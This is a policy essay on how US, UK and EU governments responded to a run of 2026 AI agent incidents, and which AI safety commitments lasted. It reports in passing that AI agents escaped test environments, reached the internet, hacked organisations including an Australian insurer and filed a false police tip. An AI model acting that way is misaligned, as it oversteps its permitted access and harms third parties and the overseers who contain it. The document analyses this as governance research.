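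The same day, Trump signed an executive order that the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) summarises as replacing the term "artificial intelligence". The order has no bearing on safety. Dickey's *AI by any other name?* explains that agencies must write "super intelligence" or "SI" in letters, websites and reports, but need not rewrite existing regulations or contracts. Trump's science adviser had 60 days, until 28 November, to propose wording for Congress.

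The order keeps the definition of AI from the National AI Initiative Act, which is broad enough to include a spam filter. Researchers and the British campaigners who want to prohibit superintelligence use the word for a hypothetical system far more capable than people. In American official documents, "superintelligence" now covers both kinds of system, which will make it harder to write a rule about the dangerous kind.

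### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October, five days after the accord, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). He first described it vaguely, writing that it would coordinate among consumers, AI companies, the government and religious groups, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to lead US AI developments*.

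The task force adopted a charter at its first official meeting on 15 October. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) describes its four leaders and how they divide the work. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, is chair, and Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon, is a vice chair. The other two leaders are Andrew Ferguson, whom Trump had put in charge of the Federal Trade Commission in 2025, and Scott Kupor, a former executive of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz.

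The charter gives the task force 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. That deadline falls well after the midterm elections. The task force asked the president's science advisers for a report on three kinds of risk: cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, biological and other dual-use dangers, and "model control and accountability". The June order did not mention loss of control, so including it slightly widens the administration's official concerns. Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, will also run a working group on the accord.

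Michael is to build a system for AI companies to warn the government early of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards). After Anthropic's disclosures, the leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late reports, weak fixes or attempts to avoid responsibility. But by the White House's account, the meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules. Stan calls the visa applications the task force's first case.

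A company that reports late would therefore break no federal rule. It might still have reason to fear the administration, which declared Anthropic a supply chain risk in March and used export controls to take two of its models off the market in June. Michael publicly defended the supply chain designation as recently as August. An incident system works best when companies can report small problems without fearing how the recipient will use the reports, and Anthropic has more reason than most to hesitate before sending Michael a full account.

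In August, before the government took up incident reporting, more than 120 organisations, including Nvidia, Cisco and CrowdStrike, proposed their own scheme, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026). Participating companies would disclose certain mishaps involving agents and keep detailed records of them. The task force could adopt that design.

California already requires large developers to report critical safety incidents, but its definition mostly requires death, injury or catastrophic harm. An agent that breaks into a website or files a false police tip would probably not qualify. Legislators wrote the state laws for rarer and worse events, so the most binding American reporting duty does not cover most of the incidents between July and October.

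The administration defended the lack of rules as deliberate. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. Neither the accord nor the task force came with new federal money for testing, and Congress had not yet approved the larger budget the president had requested for CAISI.

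### London: what was in the £600 million

On 24 October, four days before the annual Budget, the British government announced an AI security funding package that Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026) put at around £600 million. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* connected the package with the incidents during OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests.

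Ministers did not publish a total, but EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) added up the separate funding lines and reached £621 million, two-thirds of it for security.

| Item | Sum | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | £120 million | Testing, research and technical standards |
| Biosecurity | £165 million | £100 million for an AI Biosecurity Lab, £65 million to track pathogens and develop countermeasures |
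| Cyber defence | £130 million | £70 million for a centre that finds vulnerabilities, £60 million for a "National Cyber Shield" |
| **Security lines together** | **£415 million** | |
| Sovereign AI Fund | £60 million | Investment in British companies working on robotics and manufacturing |
| Research and procurement | £60 million | AI research and government contracts |
| Regional mayors | £30 million | Local AI work |
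| AI Economics Institute | £23 million | Research on AI's economic effects, over three years |
| Chip design academy | £18 million | Training |
| Challenge prize | £15 million | AI for public policy problems, starting with healthcare |
| **Other lines together** | **£206 million** | |
| Credits from OpenAI and Anthropic, not in the totals above | Up to £200 million | Use of the companies' models and computing for the biosecurity lab |

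Only the institute's £120 million, less than a fifth of the total, pays directly for testing frontier models. The cyber money would help Britain withstand an attack by an agent, though £25 million of the Cyber Shield is a challenge fund for British companies and so is partly industrial policy. Biosecurity gets the most money, but none of the disclosed incidents involved biology. A laboratory that detects pathogens and a programme of countermeasures would be just as useful against a natural outbreak. Officials had probably been developing these plans for some time, and the alarm about AI was a good opportunity to fund them.

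The total should exclude the companies' credits. OpenAI promised £100 million in computing and model credits, and Anthropic promised up to £100 million, including technical support. The companies set the prices of these services. Adding the credits to the public money would raise the package to £821 million without giving the government more money to spend. The arrangement is also a little awkward, because one part of the government will depend on free services from two companies whose models another part is supposed to test.

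It is harder to establish how much of the £621 million is new. The evidence is best for the institute's £120 million, which both Reuters and Hürriyet Daily News call extra or additional. The AI Economics Institute's £23 million is also extra. The other lines are less certain. In 2025 ministers had already promised up to £500 million for Sovereign AI, so the £60 million could be an addition to that sum or a first use of it. In April they had promised £90 million for cyber resilience, and neither Reuters nor EconoTimes makes clear whether the £130 million includes any of it.

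The Budget adds another figure that overlaps with these. In November, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) cited "another £500 million" from the Budget for testing frontier AI, cyber defences, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils, on top of £200 million from the last Spending Review. Two of those purposes match lines in the October package, so adding the £500 million to the £600 million counts some money twice. The £200 million must cover a different set of programmes, because the Spending Review had given the institute alone £240 million.

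Only the economics institute's funding line has a stated period. The lack of one matters a great deal for the AI Security Institute, which had a planned budget of £60 million a year.

| If the £120 million covers | Extra per year | Institute's annual budget |
|---|---|---|
| Two years | £60 million | £120 million |
| Three years | £40 million | £100 million |
| Four years | £30 million | £90 million |

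The new money raises the institute's planned total for the four years to 2029–30 by half, as long as the institute spends it within that period. Before this, its funding had been set to fall slowly in real terms. Among these cases, this is the clearest example of a shock leading a government to put more money into testing AI. A later spending review could still offset the increase by cutting the original £60 million.

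### Burnham's call for human control

Andy Burnham had been promising international leadership on AI since his first party conference as prime minister, where he proposed a new global code. On 30 November he went further before the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister. He told them that AI was approaching the point where it could improve itself with little or no human involvement, and that humans must always keep control of it. The AI Security Institute published its letter to him on these risks the same day, at his request.

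Burnham proposed four "guardrails" for international agreement. AI should do what people want, and people should be able to see when it goes wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The public should be confident that bad actors cannot get hold of dangerous systems. Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027, and Burnham wants the group to agree a "Manchester Compact" based on these guardrails. At home, he created and chairs an AI Cabinet Committee.

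The government's domestic plans for incident reporting are much narrower than its international ones. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which ministers intend to pass, would require organisations such as hospitals, energy suppliers and data centres to report serious attacks on them within 24 hours. A company whose AI agent carried out the attack would not have to report it, although Burnham was asking other countries to agree to such a requirement.

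Ministers had meanwhile found new reasons not to write an AI law. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, argued at the party conference that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacked the energy and data centres to build it and because copyright law made training a frontier model illegal. He added that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, told Tech Policy Press that Narayan was "overstating the position under English law", Breese reports. Copyright owners can sue a developer that trains on their work without permission, but that is not a ban on training. Narayan's argument also does not address the danger at issue, because the agents that hacked other organisations belonged to American companies and did not need British data centres.

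### Brussels: questions, then investigations

The EU was the only one of the three with a law that might apply. The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August, a few weeks into the run of incidents. By mid-October the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, The Next Web reported, citing Euronews. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

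The AI Act may not cover these incidents. It exempts research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market, and some lawyers argue that this includes escapes from a test environment. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the drafters had in mind planned trials with consenting participants, not agents that reach the internet by accident. The lawyers' argument is weakest where the model was already on sale, as Claude Haiku 4.5 was. Companies that sell powerful models in Europe must also assess and reduce the models' systemic risks, and the Commission could argue that careless testing shows a company is managing those risks poorly.

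An investigation needs staff but no new law or special funding. The AI Office's safety unit had about 40 people, who would be examining two of the best-resourced companies in the field while supervising the rest.

### Would a law cost Britain access?

Critics of both the British and American responses complained that governments had produced money, committees and promises but no power to compel developers to act. The task force in Washington cannot penalise a late report. The institute in London is getting 50% more money to test models, but companies may decline to show it their models, and ministers' earlier work on powers to compel testing had lapsed over the summer. Early in December even the head of MI6, Blaise Metreweli, said that testing before release should become the norm.

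The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, gave the government's answer on 6 December. He told the BBC that no single country could pass such a law alone, and warned against a legal step after which Britain "lost access to the frontier models" (Constantin, 2026, *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models*). He thought that making independent testing a legal duty would be counter-productive. According to the Guardian, officials also feared that the AI Security Institute could lose its early access to American models if a new regulator were created.

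Reynolds worried about whether British businesses could buy the newest models, while officials worried about whether British experts could examine them before release. The officials' worry is better founded. The institute tested Mythos and Fable before almost any other foreign body, purely on trust. Such access is valuable. The institute had recently found that two OpenAI tools could complete its hardest hacking test in five hours, which ministers would otherwise have learned from the company or an attacker.

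The evidence that companies would leave a regulated market is mixed. Meta withheld some models from the EU in 2024 and blamed unpredictable regulation. But Altman withdrew his 2023 threat to leave Europe within days, and OpenAI and Anthropic both signed the EU's code of practice and kept selling there after the fines became possible. Britain is a smaller market than the EU, so it has less bargaining power. The Labour MP Liam Byrne replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. This is legally correct, but it doesn't settle how companies would respond.

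Britain and other countries have lost access to frontier models once, in June 2026, because of an American export order that no foreign law had provoked. Voluntary cooperation did not protect them. Reynolds's position is also in tension with Burnham's, since independent checks are one of the four guardrails Burnham wants every country to accept. The two positions are compatible if Britain intends to legislate once others agree to do so. But any compact that mattered would have to include the United States, and the Trump administration has said its talks with China must not drift towards global governance.

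Formal investigations in Brussels would test Reynolds's argument better than any ministerial statement. If OpenAI and Anthropic keep releasing their newest models in Europe while the Commission investigates them, his main reason for refusing a law will be much weaker. If they start to hold models back, British ministers will have an example to support his argument, which they have so far lacked.

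## Which commitments lasted, and why

Trump ended the main safety requirement in Biden's AI order within hours of taking office, while Britain's testing institute has survived two changes of prime minister. Comparing twelve commitments from the four governments gives some idea of why some lasted longer than others.

A commitment qualifies for the table if it existed before at least one shock and involved something an outsider can check, such as a duty, a body or a sum of money. The Bletchley Declaration fails that test because it sets no duties, and the White House accord of September 2026 is too recent. The legal form is the one the commitment had when its first shock arrived. The outcomes have these meanings:

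- Kept: the legal force and main function survived.
- Renamed: the same unit carries on its main function under another name.
- Delayed: the law stands, but legislators moved the starting date.
- Cut: the commitment lost money or scope.
- Revoked: a government ended it, withdrew it or stopped pursuing it.

| Commitment | Legal form | Source of money | Shocks faced | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
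| EU rules for general-purpose models | Statute | AI Office budget | Trump's return, DeepSeek, Iran war, agent incidents | Kept |
| EU rules for high-risk systems | Statute | National authorities and companies | Trump's return, DeepSeek | Delayed, partly cut |
| EU AI Liability Directive | Proposal | None | ChatGPT, Trump's return | Revoked |
| US reporting duty for powerful models | Executive order | None of its own | 2024 election | Revoked |
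| US AI Safety Institute (CAISI) | Unit of NIST | Up to $10 million from Congress | 2024 election, Iran war, Mythos | Renamed, scope narrowed |
| NIST's AI risk framework | Statute ordering voluntary guidance | NIST's appropriation | ChatGPT, 2024 election | Kept, with edits ordered |
| Pentagon Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons | Internal policy | Pentagon budget | 2024 election, Iran war | Kept |
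| UK AI Security Institute | Unit of a ministry | Departmental budget | Two changes of government, Trump's return, agent incidents | Renamed, scope narrowed, money raised |
| UK frontier AI bill | Manifesto promise | None | Trump's return, change of prime minister, agent incidents | Revoked |
| UK computing projects | Announcement | In no budget, according to Labour | 2024 election | Cut, later restored |
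| China's Interim Measures on generative AI | Agency rules | Companies pay for tests | DeepSeek | Kept |
| China's comprehensive AI law | Entry in a legislative plan | None | DeepSeek | Revoked |

Several of these codes are open to dispute. A generous coder would call the frontier bill delayed, because British ministers never formally abandoned it. A strict coder would call the high-risk rules cut, because the delay exempts many more products. The row for the American reporting duty also omits other parts of Biden's order that survived, such as testing rules for federal agencies' own AI.

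### Testing the explanations

Seven of the eight commitments that were already law or in operation survived in some form. The exception, the American reporting duty, was only half-finished when Biden left office. Governments dropped or cancelled all four that were still plans, although Labour later restored the computing money. A plan is easy to cancel because it has no staff yet and no company has adapted to it. How far a commitment had progressed may therefore matter more to its survival than the features people usually credit.

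Legal form is the most common explanation for why some commitments lasted, and the contrast between Washington and Brussels supports it. Trump ended the reporting duty by signing an order. The EU's model rules, which covered many of the same companies, took effect on time seven months later despite American objections. The EU's high-risk rules had also not taken effect when the pressure came, and legislators postponed them after months of bargaining but did not repeal them. A statute seems to matter most before a commitment takes effect, when no staff or users can defend it. It is not essential afterwards. Both testing institutes have operated without a statute, and Directive 3000.09 is still in force even though the defence secretary could rewrite it.

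A budget line set by the legislature gave only limited protection. Congress rejected Trump's proposed $150 million cut to NIST for 2026, but although it named CAISI in writing, it set only a maximum for the center's funding. The British institute grew much faster, even though ministers can alter its funding plans. Congress has also funded the main grant to states for health emergencies for more than twenty years, but has let it shrink.

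The British institute is the best evidence that technical staff and access protect a body, because it could tell ministers what Mythos Preview could do before most users had access to the model. CAISI, the American institute, tested GPT-5.6 before the administration lifted its limits on the model. Yet CAISI already had staff and access in early 2025, when its future was in doubt, and its position improved only after senior officials found a use for its testing. The Federal News Network commentary *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (October 2026) calls for rebuilding the government's expertise, which suggests that CAISI's improvement has not reached the rest of the government.

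Commitments with a security purpose fared well in both countries. Testing for weapons and cyberattack risks continued after the two governments renamed their AI safety institutes, while the British institute dropped bias from its list of concerns. But Biden's reporting requirement also had a security purpose, and Trump ended it on his first day. A security purpose helps a commitment last only if the next government agrees about the threat, or at least wants the information.

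Support from several parties looks important in Britain, where Conservatives founded the institute and Labour expanded it. The American institute, CAISI, is a counterexample, since it began as a project of Biden's White House and continued after his presidency. Broad support also doesn't guarantee a law. The bill to give CAISI a legal basis passed its committee 29–0 but was still not law in early December.

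Industry backing may explain the British case, where companies gained from the institute and had reason to dislike the bill. But the EU kept its model rules even though more than 40 European companies asked for a pause. Industry support also isn't always enough. Anthropic and OpenAI backed the draft executive order of May 2026, but Trump cancelled the signing after calls from other technology figures.

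International ties gave British ministers a reason to keep the institute open, but the wish to stay in line with Washington also gave them a reason to postpone the frontier bill.

No feature on this list separates all the commitments that lasted from all those that failed. The institutes survived mainly because they were already running, imposed nothing on companies and could serve a new government's aims. The EU's rules for AI models imposed a good deal on companies, but survived because undoing them required the agreement of both Parliament and the member states.

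### Survival under a new purpose

A body that lasts by serving its successor's aims may stop doing what it was set up to do. To count how many American agencies had ended, Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, had to decide when a changed agency still counted as the same one. He counted an agency as surviving if it had only changed its name or moved whole into a larger body, but as terminated if its name, location and function had all changed, even if many of its staff and some of its tasks carried on.

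CAISI clearly counts as having survived, because it never left NIST. The British institute has changed its name, its home and its remit. On a strict reading of Lewis's rule, it ended in July 2026, three months before ministers raised its planned funding by half. But that reading requires treating the removal of bias from its remit and the addition of crime as a change of function. They probably weren't, since the institute tested frontier models for dangerous abilities before and after.

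A safety commitment lasts only if the promised protection survives along with the body responsible for it, and that has varied by risk. Britain still works on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Lutnick's 2025 instructions to CAISI covered cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons but not loss of control, which Biden's order had listed among the dangers. Britain arguably broke its promise on discrimination, while both governments arguably kept theirs on engineered pathogens.

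### How often agencies and programmes end

Governments close public bodies more often than people assume. Using the official US government manual, Lewis listed 426 agencies created between 1946 and 1997 and found that 251 of them had ended by 1997. He gives this as 62 percent, but 251 of 426 is 59 percent, the figure in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*.

He then used a statistical model to estimate how each circumstance affected a surviving agency's risk of ending in a given year. The risk was about 67 percent higher under a president from a different party than the one in office when the agency was created, and about twice as high when one party controlled both the White House and Congress. Agencies created by statute were about half as likely to end as those created by executive action, which supports the usual view of legal form. A separate line in the budget made no clear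 difference, which fits the evidence above that budget lines gave little protection. The risk was roughly two and a half times as high in wartime, when presidents reorganise the government to mobilise, but neither testing institute closed during the war with Iran.

Lewis's results make CAISI's survival less remarkable than it looked in early 2025. He counted 251 endings over 6,550 agency-years, an average risk of just under 4 percent a year. If the effects of a hostile president and one-party control multiply, they raise that risk roughly threefold, to about one in eight a year. Even if the lack of a statute raised it further, the institute was still more likely than not to survive Trump's first two years. This calculation is rough because Lewis left out offices too small for the manual, which might have excluded a unit the size of CAISI.

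Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, tested the belief, held by Anthony Downs among others, that an agency becomes steadily safer from closure as it ages. They reasoned that politicians cannot know at first whether a new agency will fail or defy them, and that closing one is costly and hard to reverse, so they wait for news, which arrives rarely and is usually bad. Using Lewis's data, they found that the risk of closure rises at first and peaks about five years after an agency's creation. The risk was lower when the deficit was high, perhaps because closing an agency costs money in the short run. The British and American institutes both opened in November 2023, so their risk would peak around the next U.S. presidential election, in November 2028.

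Programmes appear to last longer than the agencies that run them. *After Enactment* (Berry, Burden and Howell, 2010) tracked 2,059 federal programmes from 1971 to 2003, according to UChicago News' *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation*. Congress was most likely to change, cut or end a programme when its party make-up differed substantially from that of the Congress that had created it. The political scientist Eric Patashnik, summarising the study for the Niskanen Center, a think tank, put the risk of outright termination at about 1 percent a year in a programme's first decade, with about 15 percent ended within twenty years. That is much lower than Lewis's rate for agencies, probably because a closing agency usually hands its work to another. When Burnham abolished Britain's technology department, for example, the testing programme moved elsewhere.

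These three studies cover the United States, where power is divided. *The Politics of Agency Death*, by James, Petrovsky and colleagues, examined British executive agencies between 1989 and 2012 and found that ministers tended to close agencies that earlier ministers had set up, especially those in the news. Agencies that met their targets were no less likely to be closed, and the replacements for closed agencies performed no better. This suggests that the AI Security Institute's good reputation may not protect it. Burnham closed a department that Sunak had created but kept Sunak's institute, which had become far more prominent by then.

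### Why reforms fade without repeal

In *Reforms at Risk*, Patashnik studied what happened to American reforms after they passed, in areas including taxes, farm subsidies, airlines and government purchasing. His case studies can explain how a reform lasted or failed, but not how often reforms do either. Kelman (2008), in *How to sustain reforms*, counts six cases and reports that most of the reforms were weakened or almost wiped out, often without being repealed. Patashnik uses the term "smothering" for cases where the original law stays on the books but later policies defeat its purpose. Kelman helped lead the purchasing reforms, but he accepts the book's mixed verdict on them.

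Airline deregulation lasted because it changed who had a stake in the rules. It abolished the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had defended the old system, and bankrupted some airlines that had benefited from regulation. New airlines and new route networks then depended on the reform. Patashnik concludes that lasting reforms break up the old interests around a policy and encourage investments that are hard to reverse.

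AI safety rules have so far given companies little reason to organize their work around them. The EU's model rules have begun to do so, since companies that signed the code of practice have reason to build their testing and paperwork around it. Postponing the high-risk rules had the opposite effect, because it rewarded companies that had waited and left those that had prepared early with costs their rivals could put off. Changing the definition of a safety component at the same time comes close to undoing the high-risk rules, although the rest of them remain.

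Patashnik also told the Niskanen Center that a policy is vulnerable when its benefits are spread widely and its costs fall heavily on a few, especially if the costs come early and the benefits late. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 had that problem, and although it survived a ten-year fight, it lost its requirement that people buy insurance and several measures to control costs. A frontier AI law is in a harder position because its costs fall on a handful of rich companies and its main benefit is a disaster that does not happen, so no group of voters can point to what it gained.

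His interview also included evidence that laws passed mostly on one party's votes are more likely to be repealed, whatever the size of the majority. Labour could have passed its frontier bill alone, but a law with votes from other parties would probably have been safer under the next government.

### Disasters that did and did not lead to treaties

Most of the commitments above are national, while many AI risks cross borders. The Option Space, a newsletter on AI geopolitics, compared disasters and discoveries from other fields to see which led governments to make international agreements.

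| Event | International result | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island nuclear accident, 1979 | No treaty | Little radiation escaped, and American regulators could fix the gaps themselves |
| Discovery of the ozone hole, 1985 | Montreal Protocol, 1987 | A UN body had laid the groundwork, and industry had substitutes to sell |
| Chernobyl nuclear accident, 1986 | Two binding conventions within five months | Fallout crossed borders, and an existing agency could draft treaties |
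| SARS outbreak, 2003 | Stronger international health rules in 2005 | Governments revised an existing framework |
| Ebola outbreak, 2014 | No new binding agreement | Experts called for better coordination |
| Fukushima nuclear accident, 2011 | Non-binding action plan | Rated as severe as Chernobyl on the international scale |
| COVID-19, from 2020 | WHO Pandemic Agreement, 2025 | Governments disputed the virus's origin, and the United States stayed out |

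It concludes that agreements were more likely when five conditions were met: a trusted body able to convene governments, a clear cause, harm that crossed borders, compatible political interests, and a solution ready to use.

Chernobyl met all of these conditions. The International Atomic Energy Agency already had technical experts, lawyers who could draft treaties and the Soviet Union as a member. It produced one convention on warning other countries of an accident and another on providing help afterwards. Creating such a body during the Cold War would probably have taken years. Scientists identified the threat to the ozone layer in 1974, but the chemical industry held off regulation for ten years. By the time scientists discovered the ozone hole over Antarctica, DuPont had profitable alternatives to the harmful chemicals and had come to support a treaty.

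The scale of the harm does not explain these results. COVID-19 killed far more people than Chernobyl but led to a slower and weaker agreement, which took over three years to negotiate and has no direct means of enforcement. Fukushima is harder to fit to the five conditions, because the same agency was available as after Chernobyl. One likely reason for the weak response is that the 1986 conventions already existed, so governments saw less need for new ones.

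The AI agent incidents of 2026 met perhaps three of the conditions. The cause was clear because the companies admitted that their agents were responsible. Harm crossed borders when an OpenAI agent hacked an Australian public insurer, though not on a scale that would alarm a population. Proposals for incident reporting were ready. But no international body has the standing of the nuclear agency, and the two leading powers disagree about whether to have global rules.

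Three Mile Island may be the closest parallel. It produced no treaty, but American nuclear companies set up an institute that inspected plants and compared their performance. After Chernobyl, that institute became the model for a worldwide association of nuclear operators. The incident-reporting scheme that more than 120 organisations proposed in August 2026 could play a similar role, although voluntary reporting is much weaker than regular inspections.

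The Option Space acknowledges that its conditions overlap and should not be used for prediction. It drew the conditions from cases that people in AI governance often mention, so they were bound to fit those cases fairly well. A proper test would apply them to other disasters.

### Do warning shots help?

People who work on AI risk often call such events warning shots, meaning incidents serious enough to reveal a larger danger without being a global catastrophe themselves. They hope that officials who find the risk abstract will act once they have seen a real case. According to The Option Space, John Sherman, a former director of public engagement at the Center for AI Safety, even said he hoped for a warning shot.

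Sceptics answer that an event does not determine how people interpret it. An early failure by an AI system will probably look clumsy and easy to fix, and people who thought the risk exaggerated can cite the lack of serious damage as proof. The public also gets more used to such failures each time one happens. People can blame a careless company, a hostile state or bad software rather than AI development. Even those who accept the warning may buy more defences, often AI-powered ones, instead of slowing the work that created the danger. On this view, an event persuades only people who already understood the risk, so campaigners should spend their time explaining it now.

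Events in 2026 support part of each argument. The agent incidents changed behaviour quickly. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for eleven days, and the British government put £120 million more into its institute. Trump, who had rejected calls for a slowdown, hosted a safety accord within weeks. But none of these steps created binding law, and much of the British money went to defences against outbreaks and cyberattacks, as the sceptics would predict.

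Hardly anyone in government denied that the incidents had happened or that AI had caused them, so officials did not explain them away in quite the way the sceptics describe. The dispute was over the remedy, where a prepared proposal matters most. Sacks presented a voluntary accord as an adequate answer, and Narayan argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence.

A government without intermediate options can also overreact. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) argues for options between those extremes, citing the 18 days in June when Anthropic's two newest models were unavailable worldwide. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, leaves open how a warning shot leads to useful change, and asks whether researchers could stage controlled demonstrations that would convince decision-makers without harming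 anyone.

The evidence favours preparation as the explanation for why some commitments lasted. Britain's new testing money in 2026 went to an existing institute, and the Chernobyl conventions came from an existing agency. Warning shots have so far helped governments do more of what they could already do. Whether a worse one could produce a law where none existed is unknown, but the ozone treaty suggests that years of earlier work would still determine what the law said.

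### Limits of the comparison

Twelve commitments are too few to report as percentages, and they are not independent. The British and American institutes opened within a day or so of each other and copied each other's methods, so their similar outcomes are closer to one observation than two. Some shocks also overlapped, most clearly Trump's inauguration and the release of DeepSeek's R1. In such cases the table shows which commitments survived the period but not which shock each one survived.

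Famous commitments are also easier to find than forgotten ones. Herbert Kaufman's 1976 study counted only 27 closures among 421 American agencies, partly because it left out those created after 1923 and closed before 1973. Lewis included such short-lived agencies in the period he studied and found that 251 of 426 had ended. A list of AI commitments drawn from press coverage and official documents may be biased in the same way, since a small programme that closed quietly would leave little trace. This is a particular problem in China, which publishes no separate safety budget.

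The most serious limit on this assessment is how little time has passed. The agent incidents began in July 2026, and by early December no government had completed a full budget cycle since then. Congress had not settled CAISI's funding for 2027, and the European Commission had not opened its planned investigations. If American programmes are most vulnerable in their first decade, every AI safety body in the table still has most of that period ahead of it.
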